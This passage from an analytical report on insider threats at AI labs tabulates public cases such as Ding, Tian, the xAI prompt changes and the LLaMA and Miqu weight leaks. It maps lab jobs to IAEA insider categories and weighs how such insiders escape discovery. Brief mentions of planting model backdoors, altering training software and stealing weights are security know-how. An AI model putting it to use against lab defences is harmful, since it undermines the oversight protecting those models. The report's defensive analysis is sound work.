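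| Ding's colleague, Google: job unknown | Access | Attendance records | Probably unwitting in the theft | Helped Ding | None known | Camera footage | Admitted to Google, according to prosecutors |
| Tian, ByteDance: research intern | Access, knowledge | Training runs | Active non-violent | Alone | None known | Colleague found altered code | Partly admitted, the rest alleged |
| xAI, February 2025: unnamed employee | Access | System prompt | None, if well-meaning | Apparently alone | None known | Users read the prompt | Company account |
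| xAI, May 2025: unnamed person | Access | System prompt | Perhaps active non-violent | Unknown | Unknown | Users saw odd replies | Company account |
| Alfozan, OpenAI: product engineer | Access, knowledge | Executives' conversations | Active non-violent | Alone, as charged | State contacts alleged, but not direction | Staff found a recorder | Alleged, not guilty plea |
| Li, xAI: engineer with a broad role | Access | Source code | Active non-violent | Alone | None shown | Log review after he left | Alleged |
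| Former OpenAI employee who returned to Apple: job not public | Access | Device plans | Active non-violent | Alone, as alleged | None shown | Forensic search for another lawsuit | Alleged, Apple denies it |
| Williams, Trenchant: general manager | Access, authority, knowledge | Software exploits | Active non-violent | With an outside broker | A buyer, but no state direction shown | FBI investigation | Admitted |
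| Official at SCK CEN: senior nuclear post | None used | Perhaps nuclear material | Possible target of coercion | Not applicable | Militants filmed him | Police found the film | Filming established, purpose unknown |
| Abouammo, Twitter: partnerships manager | Access | User data | Active non-violent | With a Saudi contact | Saudi Arabia | Federal investigation | Proved |
| Alzabarah, Twitter: engineer | Access | User data | Active non-violent | With Saudi contacts | Saudi Arabia | Federal investigation | Alleged |
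| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and another company: engineers and an intern | Access | Chip security documents | Active non-violent | Together | None alleged | Google detected copying | Alleged |
| LLaMA: perhaps an approved researcher | Access | Weights | Perhaps active non-violent | Unknown | None known | Public download link | Leak established, culprit unknown |
| Miqu: customer's employee | Access | Weights of an older model | Perhaps active non-violent | Apparently alone | None known | Public posting | Company account |
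| Claude Code: unnamed staff | Access | Source code | Unwitting, in a loose sense | Unknown | None known | Public release | Company account |

Most of these cases fall into one category, so the category alone hardly distinguishes Ding, who copied chip designs, from Tian, who stopped a colleague's programs. Their targets distinguish them much better. Authority clearly mattered only in Williams's case, and nobody in the table relied on knowledge alone.

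Abouammo comes closest to being a proven passive insider, since he gave information to his Saudi contact. But prosecutors said he took bribes to look up and monitor users' accounts, which goes beyond telling somebody what he already knew. The jury also returned a mixed verdict, guilty on six counts and not guilty on five, according to the US Department of Justice.

Only the cases of Ding, Li and the Ghandali sisters seem to have started with the employer's own monitoring. Most of the others were discovered because a colleague or customer noticed something, or because the police or a court were already investigating.

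### Has an employee stolen a frontier lab's weights?

No public case appears to show an employee stealing a frontier lab's model weights. Ding took documents, xAI accuses Li of taking source code, and OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan removed any weights. RAND found in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked, but weights can leak without an employee stealing them.

In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability, through a vendor's systems (Fortune, 2026). Someone can use a model without having its weights, and Anthropic did not say that anyone had copied them. It had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had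 access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Anthropic depended on those companies to screen their own staff.

The lack of any known theft by an employee is fairly good evidence that no employee has published a frontier lab's weights, since people would probably have noticed, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. It is much weaker evidence that no employee has secretly sold them, because the buyer could run the model in private and the lab would still have its own copy.

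At least one lab may have overlooked this. The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI security. He said a lab's security official had told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. Harris heard the story through an intermediary, so its details are uncertain. But the reasoning is poor, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reasons not to show it to anyone.

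### What the evidence supports for each job

The next table covers the nine jobs graded earlier, plus product staff and outside partners. The second column gives the category that a case supports, even if the case is only an allegation. The third gives categories that fit the job's access, authority and knowledge but have no public case at an AI lab.

| Job | Category with some support | Plausible but undocumented |
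|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Active non-violent: Tian had a similar job, and Li allegedly | Passive, unwitting or coerced |
| Post-training researcher | None | Passive, or active non-violent by planting a backdoor |
| Safety researcher | None: the OpenAI dismissals do not show an adversary | Passive or unwitting |
| ML platform engineer | Active non-violent: Ding | Passive, or colluding with a code reviewer |
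| Infrastructure administrator | None at a lab: Williams had comparable access elsewhere | Active non-violent or coerced |
| Security engineer | None at a lab: Williams had some of the same powers | Passive, by describing the defences, or colluding with an administrator |
| Internal investigator | None at a lab: Williams oversaw an inquiry | Passive, by warning a suspect, or active non-violent |
| Executive | Active non-violent: Williams, at a defence contractor | Coerced, or active non-violent by changing a model's loyalty |
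| Office or support worker | None | Passive, by describing routines, or active non-violent by placing a device |
| Product staff | Active non-violent: Alfozan allegedly, and perhaps xAI's May 2025 case | Passive or unwitting |
| Outside partner with access | Perhaps active non-violent: LLaMA and Miqu | Passive or unwitting |

The violent category doesn't seem to apply to any job in the table unless the person works at a data centre. When it comes to training methods, the passive category also barely applies to office workers, because they know few that they could reveal.

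The cases differ from what a planner would have expected from job titles. In the documented cases, people who train models altered code and, allegedly, copied files, though researchers also hold secrets that they can give away in conversation. The table of cases includes an intern, a product engineer and a partnerships manager but no infrastructure administrators, who have the most dangerous combination of attributes. Williams, a general manager, could read everything on his company's secure network, although a planner would have expected someone in that job to have little technical access.

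A lab should therefore grade people by what they can open, change and overhear. It should not watch interns more closely than administrators, who can usually alter far more of the software that others depend on.

### Cases nobody hears about

Insider cases become public mostly because investigators catch somebody, a company sues, or a person confesses. Each of these is more likely to expose conduct that leaves records, such as copying files, than conversation, which leaves few.

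Suppose that in one year 20 engineers copy files from their labs and 20 researchers tell secrets to outsiders, and that each copier has a 50% chance of becoming publicly known and each talker a 2% chance. The public would hear of about ten copiers. There would be about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that it heard of no talkers, even though there were as many of them.

With 100 talkers, the chance of hearing about none would fall to about 13%, so the lack of passive insiders in court records would be some evidence against there being that many. But these percentages are invented, and nobody knows how often labs discover such conversations. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of hearing about none of the 100 would be about 90%.

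Headcount also distorts the comparison between jobs. If a lab has 50 engineers for every administrator and both are equally likely to steal, there will be about 50 engineer cases for every administrator case. Careful administrators may also be better at avoiding discovery. The absence of administrators from the table is therefore weak evidence that they are more trustworthy than engineers.

Lawsuits probably over-represent employees who leave for a rival in the same country. A company has most reason to sue in these cases, because a court can issue an order and the rival has money. Someone who goes abroad may never appear in a public case. Chance also affects which cases are discovered. OpenAI might never have investigated its former employee's alleged copying if Apple had not sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), OpenAI told a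 court that it had learned of the alleged copying through "a recent and ongoing forensic investigation arising from this lawsuit".

Companies can also keep embarrassing cases quiet. A lab may dismiss someone without explanation or choose not to tell investors that it lost a secret. Accidents are harder to hide once the result is on the internet, so the public record probably exaggerates the share of cases that end in open publication.

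The IAEA recommends that national authorities collect information about insider incidents and the measures used against them, to study trends and weaknesses. A similar confidential collection for AI labs would correct some of the bias, because it could include dismissals and near misses that never reach a court, though it would still miss informants no lab had noticed.

### Can a job have a category?

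One objection is that the categories describe conduct, so assigning them to jobs makes no sense. A pretraining researcher might fit the passive category when explaining a training method on Monday, but not when copying the code on Friday. The IAEA itself accepts that an insider may move from non-violent to violent conduct. Labelling a whole job could also lead a lab to treat honest staff as suspects.

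A planner can combine a job with a category to work out what would happen if someone in that job behaved as the category describes. The job determines the person's access, authority and knowledge, while the category specifies how far the planner assumes the person is willing to go. No table can predict what a particular researcher will do, and a lab that called its researchers "passive insiders" would be misusing the term and insulting them.

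The IAEA similarly advises operators to pair each target with a defined insider adversary, set out the actions that person would need to take, and list the protective measures they would encounter. For an ML platform engineer altering training software, the measures might include a login record, a colleague's review and a protected copy of the original code. An evaluator can then consider which of these would identify the engineer, and whether they would do so before the lab relied on the altered software.

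Matching jobs to categories also keeps a planner from treating all passive insiders alike. A receptionist who describes the guards' shifts only helps someone else steal later, while a researcher who explains a training method has already handed over the secret.

The IAEA counts an active non-violent insider as neutralised once someone identifies them, but this measure of success is a problem when applied to AI labs. At a nuclear plant, prompt identification may allow guards to recover the material before it leaves. If an AI lab identifies an employee after a rival has read the files, the employee may be convicted, but the rival will still have the information. An evaluator should therefore check both whether a lab would identify the person and whether it would do so before a rival reads the files.

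Part of the objection still holds, because jobs are a crude way to group staff, as Li's broad role at xAI shows. Where titles are vague or people change roles often, a lab should apply the categories to sets of permissions instead.

### Malicious, negligent or compromised

Many companies sort insider threats with simpler labels. A malicious insider intends harm, a negligent one is careless, and a compromised one is someone whose account or device an outsider has taken over. These labels are easy to understand and suggest who should respond. Investigators can deal with malice, trainers with negligence, and technical staff with compromised accounts and devices.

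The "negligent" label also covers some cases that the nuclear scheme does not, such as Anthropic's accidental release of code and, if xAI's account is right, the change to Grok's prompt in February 2025.

The word "malicious" would cover a guard who attacks a colleague, a researcher who sells secrets in conversation, and the thieves Ding and Williams. The nuclear categories separate these three kinds of insider because each calls for different defences.

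Motive is also hard to judge. Tian says he was protecting his teammates, and a lab shouldn't have to settle whether that is true before deciding how to protect its training software. The term "compromised" is also ambiguous, because some people might apply it to both a blackmailed employee and one whose password a hacker has stolen. The blackmailed employee knows what is happening and could ask for help, but the other may be unaware of the theft.

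INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, published by an American trade association for intelligence and national security, reviewed more than 35 types of insider threat and found that organisations had no uniform vocabulary for them. It settled on five categories: sabotage, theft of intellectual property or defence information, fraud, unintentional threats and workplace violence.

INSA's list has two advantages over the IAEA's. It separates theft from sabotage, which puts Ding and Tian in different categories. Unlike the IAEA's definition of an insider, INSA's definition of an insider threat also includes people who once had authorised access, so it covers a former researcher who reveals a secret from memory months after leaving.

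The list still fits AI labs imperfectly. INSA defines sabotage as destroying property, but someone who plants a backdoor may leave the model working normally. Its definition of fraud includes modifying data, but only for personal gain, so a backdoor planted for ideological reasons might fit neither definition. INSA also counts both revealing a secret in conversation and copying files as theft, although a lab would need different measures to prevent each.

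A lab can use more than one scheme. The corporate labels are useful for recording incidents and deciding who should handle them, and INSA's list is useful for describing the harm. The nuclear categories are better for designing and testing defences, because they specify what an insider would do and what might make that person stop.
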